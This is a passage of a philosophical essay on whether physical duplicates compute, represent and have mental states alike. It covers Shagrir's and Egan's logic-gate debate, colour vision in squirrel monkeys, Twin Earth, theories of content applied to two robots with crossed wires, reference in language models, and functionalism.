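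One objection is that the circuit has three levels, so the three-band table gives its real structure, and adding and OR are two simplified descriptions of it. Shagrir first replies that it doesn't matter which structure is deeper, because scientists count the one that underlies the task as the computation. This won't persuade anyone who thinks the three-band table is the real computation, because they reject the second step. His other reply changes the example so that the voltages have only two levels and carry out the addition, while the temperatures of the same gates happen to follow the OR pattern. There may then be no single deeper rule from which both patterns follow. This reply is better, but an internalist about computation could still say that the circuit performs both computations, one in its voltages and one in its temperatures, and that a user merely ignores one of them.

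Shagrir also considers the worry that a system's task depends on the observer's interests. He replies that the visex extracts depth and does not digest food, whatever those interests are. This reply is convincing for an organ with a job in a living animal, but less so for the loose circuit, which has no task until somebody gives it one.

On this argument, the visex and the audex in Davies's example may or may not perform the same computation. They do, as Egan says, if the dividing lines are in the same places for light and for sound. But the dividing line might be at 5 millivolts in the visex, where the receptors stay below it for one intensity of light and go above it for another, and at 2.5 millivolts for the same receptors in the audex. Gates that work as AND in the visex could then work as OR in the audex. Even so, the facts that determine which computation each performs might lie elsewhere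 in the two creatures' heads. Shagrir says that the computation depends on the outside world only if content does, and he doesn't argue here that content does.

### A third colour for squirrel monkeys

In the preprint *Computational Externalism*, Richmond (2024) tries to address the question without relying on toy circuits or theories of content. He asks what determines which computational structure a brain has in the first place. He says philosophers have mostly argued about classification, or whether one structure counts as the same computation when it operates on different representations. By his count, only four philosophers, including Shagrir, have held that the environment helps determine that structure.

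Richmond nevertheless begins with a toy network to explain the idea. Light of about 400 nanometres excites input unit A, and infrared light of about 900 nanometres excites input unit B. Both connect to an output unit, which fires if its total input is above zero. The animal's cornea blocks infrared, so B is always silent and the output depends on A alone, which Richmond writes as f(A). Then the species evolves a cornea that lets infrared through, while the connections between the units stay the same. B now inhibits the output unit, which computes f(A/2 − B). If A and B are both 1, the total is −0.5 and the output unit stays silent. With the old cornea, the total was 0.5 and the unit fired.

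The real case is colour vision. Humans have three types of cone cell in the retina, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Circuits behind the cones compare their signals. One such comparison is

aL(λ) − bM(λ)

where L(λ) and M(λ) are the responses of the two cone types to the incoming light and a and b are weights. People with normal vision are trichromats, which means that a mixture of three suitably chosen lights can match any colour they see. For a dichromat, two lights are enough.

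Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone. In a study published in 2009, Mancuso and colleagues injected the retinas of adult males with a virus carrying the gene for a third cone pigment. As soon as a significant number of cones were making the pigment, the monkeys could tell apart colours they had previously confused. Most researchers think this happened too quickly for the early circuits of the retina to have rewired, and the animals were well past the age when the brain is most adaptable. Richmond acknowledges the evidence isn't conclusive. Mice genetically engineered to have a third pigment also seemed to gain a dimension of colour vision, but they had grown up with the pigment, and a few researchers think they were responding to texture or brightness instead.

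One proposal about how old wiring could do something new comes from Chang and colleagues, who published it in 2013. Some cells in the retina receive an excitatory signal from one cone in the centre of a small patch and inhibitory signals from the cones around it. In a simplified version, the cell takes the response of the central cone and subtracts the average of four neighbours. If all five are M cones and the light is even, the result is M − M = 0 whatever the colour, so the cell responds only to differences in brightness across the patch, which helps with seeing shapes. Now turn the central cone and two of its neighbours into L cones. Under the same even light, the cell gives

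L − (2L + 2M)/4 = (L − M)/2

and it has become a colour detector. Other researchers think that the cells already compared S with M, and that the new cones split this comparison in two. On either proposal, Richmond says, the circuits behind the cones have the same causal structure as before and a different computational structure.

The obvious reply is that the circuits perform the same computation throughout. The cell subtracts the average of the neighbours from the centre both before and after the injection, and the toy network was always computing f(A/2 − B), with B at zero. Richmond doesn't rule this out, but it would mean that dichromats had always computed L − M without any L cones, and he knows of no scientist who describes them that way. The strength of this objection depends on how far scientists' usual descriptions should settle the question. An engineer who knew the cell's full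 rule could have predicted what the new pigment would do, which seems a good reason to call that rule the computation.

If the computation did change, an internalist has to say what inside the animal made the difference. Richmond considers several candidates. A new type of cone is not enough, because it might have nearly the same sensitivity as an old one or feed only into the circuit that tracks day and night. A new type with its own sensitivity that feeds into the colour circuits is not enough either, because many women have four or five types of cone and appear to perform the same colour computations as everyone else. Small details of wiring differ between any two animals, so they can't explain what trichromats have in common. Patterns of activity change whenever someone shuts their eyes or puts on reversing goggles, but nobody says that the person's computational structure changes too.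 Being a trichromat would mark the right difference, but it is defined by reference to lights in the environment.

The injection changed the monkeys' eyes, so the whole animals before and after it are not duplicates, and the experiment can't show that duplicates might differ in what they compute. Richmond concedes this and argues that supervenience is the wrong test for externalism. For him, externalists about computation are those who think that any account of what fixes a brain's computational structure has to mention the environment. Such an account might mention every environment that interests cognitive scientists, not just the one the brain is in. The structure would then stay the same when the brain moved, and duplicates would always share it. Richmond finds this kind of externalism more plausible than one based only on the present environment. His conclusion is therefore compatible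 with Egan's claim that physical duplicates are computational duplicates.

The experiment is closer to a comparison of duplicates if the core includes only the circuitry behind the cones and the pigments belong to the input mapping. The core then keeps its connections while the input mapping changes. But the new signals also change the core's activity, so the core before and after the change is like two copies of a network with the same weights and different inputs. Only a case like Shagrir's can show a difference in computation between systems whose activity also matches.

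Richmond argues that even a perfect map of every neuron and connection in a brain, which some neuroscience projects aim to produce, would not reveal what the brain computes. His example is the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons drove the simulated fly. Scientists have a detailed map of its neurons but still can't explain its behaviour well. He is also wary of experiments that stimulate one cone at a time, which never happens outside a laboratory because the eye's optics blur the light.

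Richmond applies the same reasoning to explainable AI, the attempt to make neural networks' behaviour intelligible. Researchers can read every weight in a network and still not understand it. He thinks this is because its computational structure depends partly on its training data, its test data and the data it meets in use. On his view, nobody could conclude from a language model's internal vectors alone that it uses a model of the world. He limits the claim to research that borrows neuroscience's notion of computation, and he tests no network. A simpler explanation for the difficulty is that a large network has too many weights for anyone to follow. But researchers who match groups of activations to the variables of a simpler program do have to choose the groups, much as someone has to choose where to divide the voltages in Shagrir's circuit.

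### One gate and two robot arms

Shagrir has since put the problem to Egan in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a commentary on her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. He describes a gate whose output is low when both inputs are low and high otherwise. It is an OR gate if high means true, but an AND gate if low means true, because its output is then true only when both inputs are.

Shagrir then connects the gate to a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grip. In one arrangement, a sensor sends a high voltage when something presses on it, and a high output moves the arm, so pressure on either side moves it. In the other, a sensor sends a low voltage under pressure and a low output moves the arm, so it moves only when something presses on both sides. Shagrir says that OR explains the first arm's movement and AND explains the second's, although the gate is the same.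 He attributes the difference to what the voltages represent.

Egan denies this in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. How the gate responds to a given voltage is an internal fact about it, and the external facts that matter are causal ones about which voltages reach it. What the gate does at each voltage, she says, fully determines its computation. An electrician could explain both arms without mentioning representation, but would have to describe the sensors and the motor as well as the gate, and the arms differ only in how the gate is connected to them.

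If the gate's computation is just its table of voltages, the gates in both arms perform the same computation, and "OR" and "AND" are labels for how the gate is connected. Some philosophers accept this, but it is awkward for Egan because she counts mathematical content as part of the theory, and true and false are the mathematical content of a logic gate. Shagrir raised this difficulty in his commentary, and Egan doesn't address it in her reply. If the labels are part of the computation, something outside the gate determines which one applies, whether or not it is a meaning.

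Gualtiero Piccinini proposes that the gate's causal links to its immediate inputs and outputs are enough to determine what it computes. Shagrir objects that the same ambiguity can arise for a whole system, including its sensors and motors, and for that reason other philosophers have appealed to facts about the environment. The immediate links are enough for the two arms, at least, because anyone who traces the wires from the sensors to the motor can tell which arm needs pressure on both sides.

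## Whether their states are about the same things

Two systems with matching cores that perform the same computation may still represent different things. In the two best-known arguments for this, the duplicates are also wired the same way and have matching bodies and matching histories of internal states.

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance he called XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, a man on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth both say "water". Putnam held that the man on Earth refers to H2O and his duplicate to XYZ, because "water" means the same liquid as the samples that people around the speaker point to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam drew this conclusion about words, and Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended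 it to thoughts.

In Burge's own example, the duplicates differ in how the people around them use a word, rather than in the liquid around them. A patient called Bert tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh, and the doctor corrects him, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Bert's duplicate, Ernie, grew up where people use "arthritis" for a disease of the joints and muscles, so nobody corrects him when he says the same thing. Burge concluded that Bert has a false belief about arthritis, while Ernie's belief is about some other disease.

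Kent Bach and Tim Crane reply that Bert doesn't share his doctor's concept. He draws the same odd conclusions about arthritis as Ernie, so the two men probably have the same concept. Experimental philosophers have found that people disagree about such cases. One example depends on a hidden chemical difference and the other on how other people use a word, and neither is much like crossing the wires to a robot's motor.

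### A war, a coin and a man in a robot

Jerry Fodor's *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) attacked artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular, as Dennett recalled in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991). Procedural semantics is the view that a sentence's meaning is the procedure a computer or brain carries out when it processes the sentence. Fodor used an example from Georges Rey in which one program simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess. By an unlikely accident, both translate into the same machine code, the elementary instructions a computer carries out. A machine running either program goes through the same internal steps, according to the passage from Fodor that Rapaport quotes in *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015).

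In this example, the two machines go through exactly the same internal states from start to finish. Neither has any connection to a tank or a chessboard, so they differ only in what their programmers wrote the programs to simulate. Fodor concluded that translating a sentence into machine code can't explain how the sentence comes to be about a tank, because the code only directs the machine's own operations. Real programs sometimes come close to this. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray data that, with a few changes, also solves Sudoku puzzles.

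The same run can even be right for one group of users and wrong for another. Rapaport discusses an example of Michael Rescorla's in which two computers run the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Users of the first computer write numbers in base 10, and users of the second write them in base 13. Given "115" and "20", both computers print "5", which is correct in base 10. In base 13, "115" means 169 + 13 + 5 = 187 and "20" means 26, so the correct answer is 1. Rapaport replies that a computer set up for base 13 would have a different internal setting and would print the right answer. A sensible engineer would build it that way, but then the two machines would differ internally, unlike Rescorla's pair.

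In a 1987 essay, Daniel Dennett describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It enters a state he calls Q when a coin passes its tests, though a metal slug of the right size and weight can also put it into Q by mistake. The machine is then moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin passes the same tests. The mechanism, including the coin slot, stays the same, but the local coins change and the owner's purposes may too. If the machine is there by accident, a quarter-balboa puts it into Q by mistake, just as a slug would. If a Panamanian drinks company chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter would put it into Q by mistake. Dennett thinks no deeper fact about the machine settles the doubtful cases in between, and he thinks the same is true of people.

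John Searle's 1980 case is about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following English rules for manipulating the symbols. One reply was that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors. The man doesn't know this, and Searle argues that he understands no more than before.

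Searle gives the man extra symbols and extra rules for the robot, so the original room and the robot are not strict duplicates. He holds fixed only the type of work the man does and his ignorance of what the symbols are for. We could easily make the case strict by having the man handle the same symbols in the same order in both places. Even then, the case would be better evidence about what the man understands than about what the symbols mean. A nerve cell in the spine may well carry an instruction to move a leg without knowing that it does. Fodor made a related point in his published reply to Searle. He agreed that running a program isn't enough for meaning, but thought that the right causal connections to the world might be, and that a connection through a man in the robot's head was not the right kind.

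### What makes a state about a box

Theories of content try to explain which connections determine what a state is about. Robots A and B are a useful test of these theories. Both run the same network, which was trained on A's wiring. When the network outputs +0.3, A turns left, away from a box on its right, but B turns right because its wires are crossed. With an ordinary camera, B then hits the box. With the camera that flips the picture, B avoids a box on its left.

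On one theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, as smoke carries information about fire. Fodor came to hold a version of this theory, which Brook (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describes as the view that content is information, a relation between brain and world. The theory has to allow for mistakes. If a shadow can also cause +0.3, the state might seem to be about boxes or shadows, and then it would never be wrong. Fodor's solution was that the state is about boxes if shadows cause it only because boxes do. If boxes stopped causing it, shadows would stop too, but if shadows stopped causing it, boxes would still do so.

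When B has an ordinary camera, the state +0.3 is about a box on the right in both robots, because the crossed wires come after the state and don't help cause it. If B has the flipped camera instead, a box on the left causes the state in B, so its content differs between the robots even though every activation matches.

Another group of theories appeals to function. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. On these theories, a state likewise represents what evolution or learning selected it to indicate or bring about. Training selected the robots' weights because they steered A correctly, so +0.3 means "go left" in B as well. With the flipped camera, B makes one error about where the box is and another in how it turns, and the two cancel out each time. That description is acceptable for B's first minute in the corridor, but hard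 to believe after a year in which the owner has kept B because it never hits anything.

In Ruth Millikan's version, a state's content depends on the mechanisms that use it, which she calls its consumers. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. Millikan would say that the signal behind the snap is about food, because the frog's digestion benefited in the past only when the thing was food. The content of a command is what its consumer is supposed to do in response. In the robots, the consumer is the motor unit. If B's unit came off the same production line as A's and somebody crossed the wires by accident, +0.3 still means "go left". The answer is less clear if B's builder designed the unit to turn right at +0.3, because Millikan's theory requires a producer and a consumer that selection has fitted to each other. Here, one person trained the network for one motor, and another designed the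 motor for a different network.

Donald Davidson and Dennett start from the whole agent instead. In Ludwig's summary of Davidson's argument, an interpreter must take a speaker's simplest thoughts to be about the events that cause them, and can't find the speaker massively mistaken about the world. Someone who knows nothing about A and sees B hit one box after another would say that B heads for boxes, which is simpler than saying that B tries to avoid them and keeps failing.

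The table gives the content of +0.3 in robot B on each of these theories.

| What fixes content | Crossed wires, ordinary camera | Crossed wires, flipped camera |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable causes | box on the right, as in A | box on the left |
| Trained function | "go left", as in A | "go left" at first, as in A |
| Use by the motor | "go left" if the crossing is a fault, otherwise unclear | the same, until someone keeps B because it works |
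| Interpretation of the whole robot | "go right, towards the box" | "go right, away from the box" |

The theories disagree partly because they answer different questions. A designer could use the causes of the network's state to determine what it reports about the corridor, and the motor's job to determine what it commands. With an ordinary camera, A and B would then share the same report even if their commands differed. But the theories also disagree about the command alone.

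*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) describes a biological version from a workshop talk by the philosopher Lisa Miracchi. Suppose one species of frog uses a circuit to detect flies, and another species uses a very similar circuit to detect ants. The two circuits follow the same steps and send similar signals, but one means "fly detected" and the other "ant detected". What causes each signal, what it evolved to do and how the frog uses it all support this verdict, as long as the first species normally meets and eats only flies and the second only ants.

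The talk used the frogs to illustrate an approach that Miracchi rejects, in which one describes the mechanism without mentioning meaning and adds the meaning afterwards. Egan's "gloss" is an example. Miracchi thinks this leaves meaning with no effect on what an animal does. In her view, an animal represents a fly through many mechanisms rather than one signal. These mechanisms respond to feedback and stand in for one another when one fails, much as several mechanisms together keep a body warm. Some people at the workshop replied that the remarkable thing about brains is that meaningless parts can behave as if meanings affected them. Miracchi may be right that real frogs are not this simple, but that doesn't explain what would go wrong if someone swapped two circuits that did match. Her stronger point is that the circuit may be only a small part of what represents the fly.

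### When the content changes

The theories also disagree about what a working robot's states mean a minute after an engineer crosses its wires or flips its camera.

Philosophers have discussed this question mostly through cases of slow switching. Someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it and goes on using and talking about what she calls "water". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens think that a person's current surroundings always determine what she is thinking about, so the change is immediate. Burge thinks that it is gradual. In his view, when the traveller looks at a glass of XYZ on her first day, she falsely thinks that it is water. After some years of dealing with XYZ and the people who talk about it, her thoughts are about XYZ, so the same sentence in her head is now true.

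Paul Boghossian used these cases against externalism about content. The traveller can't tell that her thoughts have changed, yet people seem to know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. Burge answered that when she thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the larger thought contains the smaller one, so "water" has the same content in both, whichever planet she is on. This accounts for her knowledge of what she is thinking now, but it doesn't help her compare today's thought with last year's. If her brain goes through the same states as that of a duplicate who stayed on Earth, nothing in it indicates when her thoughts changed.

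On the theory of reliable causes, the state's content changes as soon as the camera flips, because from then on a box on the left would cause +0.3. An interpreter needs to see a few boxes before assigning the new content. On a theory of function, the state keeps its old content until something selects it for a new job, and this selection need not involve any learning. Dennett's drinks machine acquires its new function when a company in Panama chooses it, without any change to its internal parts.

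Dennett later added a story about frogs in a zoo where keepers throw food pellets past them. After enough generations, all the frogs descend from ancestors that survived by catching pellets, but there was no single day when their signals stopped being about flies. If the signal was about food all along, as Millikan holds, then what it is about hasn't changed.

If a robot's states can get new contents only through retraining, two copies of a trained network could never come to differ in content while their weights stayed the same, because retraining changes the weights. They could if an owner's choice is enough to give the states new contents.

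In Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into a physical copy of him. The copy walks home and greets his friends, but it has no history. It never learned the sound "house" in a setting that could give the sound a meaning, so Davidson concluded that the copy means nothing by its words and has no thoughts.

Ludwig points out that other forms of externalism about content give different answers. If the copy's dispositions and current environment fix content, the copy would have thoughts as soon as it appeared. If other speakers' usage also matters, it would have some thoughts, though perhaps fewer than Davidson had. On many theories, its names might fail to refer. Ludwig knows whom he means by a name partly through descriptions such as "the man I met last Friday in my office", which would pick out nobody for a copy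 that did not exist last Friday.

Ludwig thinks Davidson's argument mixes an obvious claim with a doubtful one. The copy plainly can't remember or recognise anyone, because both require a past. But if learning a word just causes someone to be disposed to use it in certain ways, the copy already has those dispositions. Ludwig also asks readers to imagine that he himself is such a copy. He would be wrong about being married, having friends and having agreed to write a paper, but only a being with thoughts could be wrong about those things. Davidson could reply that this assumes the copy has thoughts, so the example mostly shows that intuition doesn't clearly favour Davidson's view.

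A computer version would be a network whose randomly set weights happened to match those of a trained one. Even 1,000 weights of 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 16,000 possible settings, so such a match will not happen in practice. Copying a file, however, is a causal process that starts from the trained network, so on most historical theories the copy inherits the original's past, just as a printed page inherits its meaning from the manuscript.

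### The case for narrow content

Internalists about content think that duplicates share some kind of content as well as causes and effects. Fodor once gave an influential reason for this, which he called the formality condition. As Devitt (1991) quotes it in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of the representations they work on. If two people's representations have the same form, their mental processes run the same way whatever the representations are about. Fodor and McGinn added that psychologists explain what people do by what they think. When a thirsty man on Earth and his duplicate both reach for a glass, it seems unnecessary to explain their movements by different thoughts, since the difference between H2O and XYZ affected neither movement.

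Fodor proposed in 1987 that narrow content is a rule that gives a wide content for each setting. The word "I", for example, follows the same rule for everyone: it refers to whoever says it, so different speakers use it to refer to different people. The narrow content of "water" would give H2O if the thinker grew up on Earth and XYZ if he grew up on Twin Earth.

Externalists answer that psychologists often want to explain more than movements, such as why one man drinks water and the other doesn't, or why robot B hits a box while robot A avoids one. *Externalism before language* argues that some explanations need states that involve the world, so the usual internalist test, which is to count whatever states the best science needs, sometimes favours externalism. This seems right for robot B's collision, but it is compatible with using narrow content to explain why the two networks send the same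 number. Fodor himself gave up narrow content in the 1990s.

Even if Putnam is right about "water", some thoughts may still be narrow. Ludwig argues that even if ordinary reports of people's thoughts describe wide contents, it doesn't follow that nobody has any other kind. In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers thinks that names and words for natural substances could vary in the way "water" does. He thinks "zero", "and", "friend" and "cause" could not, at least when the speaker isn't relying on other people's usage, so a duplicate anywhere would mean the same by "zero".

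Chalmers has to answer a case invented by Justin Fisher, in which even these words seem to depend on the environment. One species evolved where pulses of cosmic rays arrive every hundredth of a second, and its brain needs them to work. Another species evolved without the pulses, and its brain works only without them. Two individuals, one from each species, could briefly have physically identical brains while one is driving a car and the other is playing the saxophone. It would be strange to say that they were having the same thoughts.

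Chalmers concedes the point about brains that match only in their momentary state. He now requires duplicates to share "local dispositions" too, meaning that each internal state tends to lead to the same next state in both. In a network, the weights largely determine how one set of activations leads to the next. Two networks with the same activations at one instant but different weights would be like Fisher's two creatures, and matching the weights too removes the problem. On this view, the environment matters only where it affects how the core runs.

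### Two thoughts in one head

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne's book *Narrow Content*, from 2018, contains a more general argument. People assess thoughts as true or false, so a narrow content ought to help determine when a thought is true. It can't do this alone. Suppose two duplicates each think "I am in Paris", and only one of them is. Defenders of narrow content therefore say that a content is true or false relative to a thinker, a time and a world. With c for the content, the truth value is

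V(c, thinker, time, world)

The duplicates can share c and differ in truth value because they are different thinkers.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne imagine a single thinker whose body and brain are symmetrical from left to right, and who has a thought in one half that exactly matches a thought in the other. The two thoughts can be about different objects, one on each side, and one can be true while the other is false. If narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker, the two thoughts have the same c. They also have the same thinker, time and world, so the formula has to give them the same truth value, which is wrong for at least one of them.

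The argument also applies to a more ordinary case, a hypothetical network with two cameras, each feeding one of two branches with identical weights. The left camera faces a ball, and the right camera faces a photograph that produces exactly the same picture. Both branches output 0.9, the signal for a ball. Only the left branch is correct, even though the two have the same weights and activations and belong to one system at one moment.

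A defender of narrow content could add another item to the formula, such as which camera the branch is using. That gives the right answers, but it comes close to the view that each thought is true if the thing it is connected to is as the thought represents it, and externalists think exactly this connection matters. A defender could also give up the idea that narrow content has truth conditions and say that the two branches share a role in the system. The argument doesn't count against that more modest view, on which robots A and B share something worth describing. But it is doubtful whether a role without truth conditions should count as content.

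### What a language model's words refer to

A language model trained only on text has no camera, so it can be connected to the world only through the people who wrote the text. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank can tell her that the network has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. It helps more to know that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. With other training data, the same starting network could have learned to predict political affiliation.

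Cappelen and Dever argue that content in AI systems depends on external facts such as this history. They also think existing externalist theories fit humans too closely, and that philosophers need to make them more abstract before applying them to machines. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think the standard theories may already be enough. They compare a text message from a student called Luke, which reads "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with an ants' trail in the sand that happens to look like the same sentence. Gödel proved this, not Peano, and Luke has never read anything else about Peano, so almost everything he believes about him is wrong. Luke's message is still about Peano, while the ants' trail isn't about anybody.

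On this account, Luke's word refers because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a language model is trained on the sentence that Luke read, the string it receives has the same history. Sceptics say that a model receives only the form of words, and that form can't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words have a history even if the model has no access to it. They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer, which would depend on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. They treat it as a separate question whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does.

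Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history alone can't determine reference even for people. An explanation of why "water" refers to one thing and not another has to cite something that distinguishes the two. History distinguishes H2O from XYZ, because only H2O was present when people on Earth came to use the word. But oxygen was present every time too, so history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Saying that speakers rely on chemists doesn't help much either, because chemists use the word loosely when they want a warm bath for a test tube and strictly when they are studying isotopes.

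Ostertag also points out that Saul Kripke, whose theory Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, required both a causal chain and an intention: someone who learns a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. It is an open question whether language models have such intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* concludes that what models write has no meaning, though readers can still gain knowledge from it. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for a narrow class of expressions and warn against extending it to others.

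Ostertag's objection weakens the claim that history alone fixes reference, but it has less force against the comparison of duplicates. He accepts that history can explain why "water" refers to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. The way people use the word might supply what history leaves out. English speakers say that they drink water, that ice is frozen water and that water contains oxygen, and they don't say any of this about oxygen. A model learns many such patterns from text, and copies of the model share them. History and patterns of use might then fix reference together, though that would no longer be the simple theory Ostertag attacks.

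### Copies with one training history

Two copies of a language model have the same weights and the same training history, so if training history determines what a word refers to, the word refers to the same thing in both copies, wherever people use them. This view is reasonable for words like "Peano" or "oxygen", but it doesn't cover words that a copy learns during a conversation.

Suppose two strangers each ask a different copy of the same model to write a birthday message for "my sister Anna". They type the same words, and neither copy makes random choices, so the copies have identical activations from start to finish and produce the same message. If the name in the message refers to anyone, it refers to a different woman in each case, because each copy got the name from a different person. An engineer couldn't tell which Anna a message was for by examining the model, but could easily tell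 by checking who sent the request.

Common nouns can produce a similar result. Suppose two people ask a model how to keep chips crisp. The one in London means hot fried potatoes, and the one in Chicago means the cold slices that come in a bag. The model's training text contains both uses. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many linguistic communities at once, and that this could make the reference of its words more indeterminate than that of people's words. "Chips" in the model's reply may refer to whatever the person asking meant, or it may have no definite reference until somebody reads it.

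The purpose of a copy can change as well. Suppose the bank sells a copy of SmartCredit to a car insurer, which doesn't retrain it. The insurer uses the scores to set its prices, and keeps the program because people with low scores turn out to have more accidents. At the bank, Lucie's 550 measures her creditworthiness. If training fixes the content, her 550 at the insurer also measures her creditworthiness, and the insurer is merely using it as a clue to how she drives. If present use can replace the original function, as it did for the drinks machine in Panama, her 550 at the insurer is about her driving.

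## Whether they have the same kinds of mental state

Two states about the same box can still be of different kinds, such as a belief and a wish. Many philosophers think the difference lies in what causes each state and what it causes in turn. This view is called functionalism. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block 1978) describes it as the view that each type of mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain sensory inputs and mental states. On this view, what a state is made of doesn't matter, so a creature without neurons could have the same type of state.

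Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents.

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | nothing comes out, go to state 2 | a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | a Coke, stay in state 1 | a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

Very roughly, state 1 is wanting a dime and state 2 is wanting a nickel, though Block adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything. The two states could be lever positions or voltages in a chip, as long as they link the coins, the drinks and each other as the table specifies, but the table has to include the coins and the drinks.

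The same is true of a definition of pain. Suppose our whole theory of pain is that skin damage causes it, that it causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist replaces the mental words with variables:

x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes "Ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F₁.

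The right-hand side no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry", but it still mentions the skin, the cry and the brow. A serious theory would need far more causes and effects, because anyone could build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "Ouch" that met this definition without being in pain.

The inputs and outputs also need descriptions that don't assume a mind, and these are hard to give. Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

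### Snakes and the economy of Bolivia

Block thinks no list of inputs and outputs can cover every creature that could have a mind. If the outputs are movements of arms and legs, the list excludes snake-like creatures, and it is easy to imagine one with a mind. If the inputs and outputs are signals in neurons, the list excludes every machine. A functionalist could write a separate list for each species, but that wouldn't explain what creatures in pain have in common, and it would leave out creatures that might have existed but don't.

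Block also imagines someone so badly burned that her best way of communicating is to send Morse code through her brain waves, thinking an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. Her brain is then part of her output device. Functionalists say that minds can be made of so many different things that no single physical description fits them all. If they are right, no single physical description fits all outputs either, because whatever a mind is made of can be part of how it produces them.

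The alternative is to number the inputs and outputs without describing them. Any system then qualifies if its states, inputs and outputs affect one another in the right pattern. Block imagines a rich sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances to follow the same pattern as his own mind. Functionalists would have to say that the economy has the sheikh's mental states, which Block thinks is obviously false. He does not consider the argument conclusive, but he says it puts the burden on functionalists to find a description that includes the snakes and excludes Bolivia's economy.

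If a functionalist theory identifies inputs and outputs only by number, any two duplicates with the same history of activation have the same kinds of mental state. Robots A and B both receive input 1 and give output 1, even though B's wires are crossed. If the theory specifies which way the wheels turn, the robots differ. So a functionalist who defines inputs and outputs by the outside world, in order to deny that Bolivia's economy has a mind, may also have to say that duplicates have different kinds of state. She can avoid this by excluding Bolivia for what is inside it, for example by requiring a brain or a computer, because duplicates will either both meet that requirement or both fail it.

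### Where the role stops

In later work, Block called a functional role "short-arm" if it stops at the edge of the body and "long-arm" if it reaches out to things in the world. Robots also require a distinction between the network and the rest of the body, because the wires to B's motor are inside its body but outside its network. In robot A, a box on the right causes the number +0.3, which turns the robot left. The table compares this role with the number's role in robot B.

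| Where the role stops | B with crossed wires and an ordinary camera | B with crossed wires and a flipped camera |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the network | same as in A | same as in A |
| Edge of the robot | different, because the wheels turn right | different, because the light comes from the left and the wheels turn right |
| The box | different, because B hits it | same, because B steers clear of it |

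If the role stops at the edge of the network, duplicates never differ in kind. If it stops at the edge of the robot, flipping the camera makes their states differ in kind, which is odd. A mirror image of a person would pull her left hand off a stove where the original pulled her right, and nobody would conclude that only one of them was in pain. The long-arm role is more sensible here, since it treats avoiding a box as the same behavior whichever side the box is on. But it also makes a person's wish to reach for a cup depend on whether her arm works, unless the role includes what the wish would normally cause.

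Crossed wires change what a command achieves, while connecting the output wire to a display could turn the command into a forecast. If a driver who couldn't see the display happened to steer this second robot exactly as A's network steers A, the two networks' activations could still match throughout. Judged by its long-arm roles, +0.3 would then resemble an intention in A and a prediction in the second robot.

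An internalist could compare the network that has the display to a small child in the passenger seat with a toy steering wheel. As long as the car goes where she turns the wheel, she may think she is driving. She still intends to turn left, rather than merely predicting that the car will, even though her wheel isn't connected to anything. This is a good reply, but it is persuasive partly because the child has previously steered tricycles and other things that did respond.

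### The madman and the hot stove

David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes an imaginary madman and an imaginary Martian who both feel pain. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes the madman's pain, which makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to stop it. The Martian dislikes pain as much as anyone and tries to get away from whatever causes it, but he has no neurons. His pain is the filling of small cavities in his feet with fluid, which happens when someone pinches him.

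If pain is a human brain state, the Martian can't have it, and if pain is whatever plays the usual role, the madman can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, Lewis reconciled the reasons for functionalism with the reasons for the identity theory, which holds that mental states are brain states. On his account, someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in his population, whatever that state does in him.

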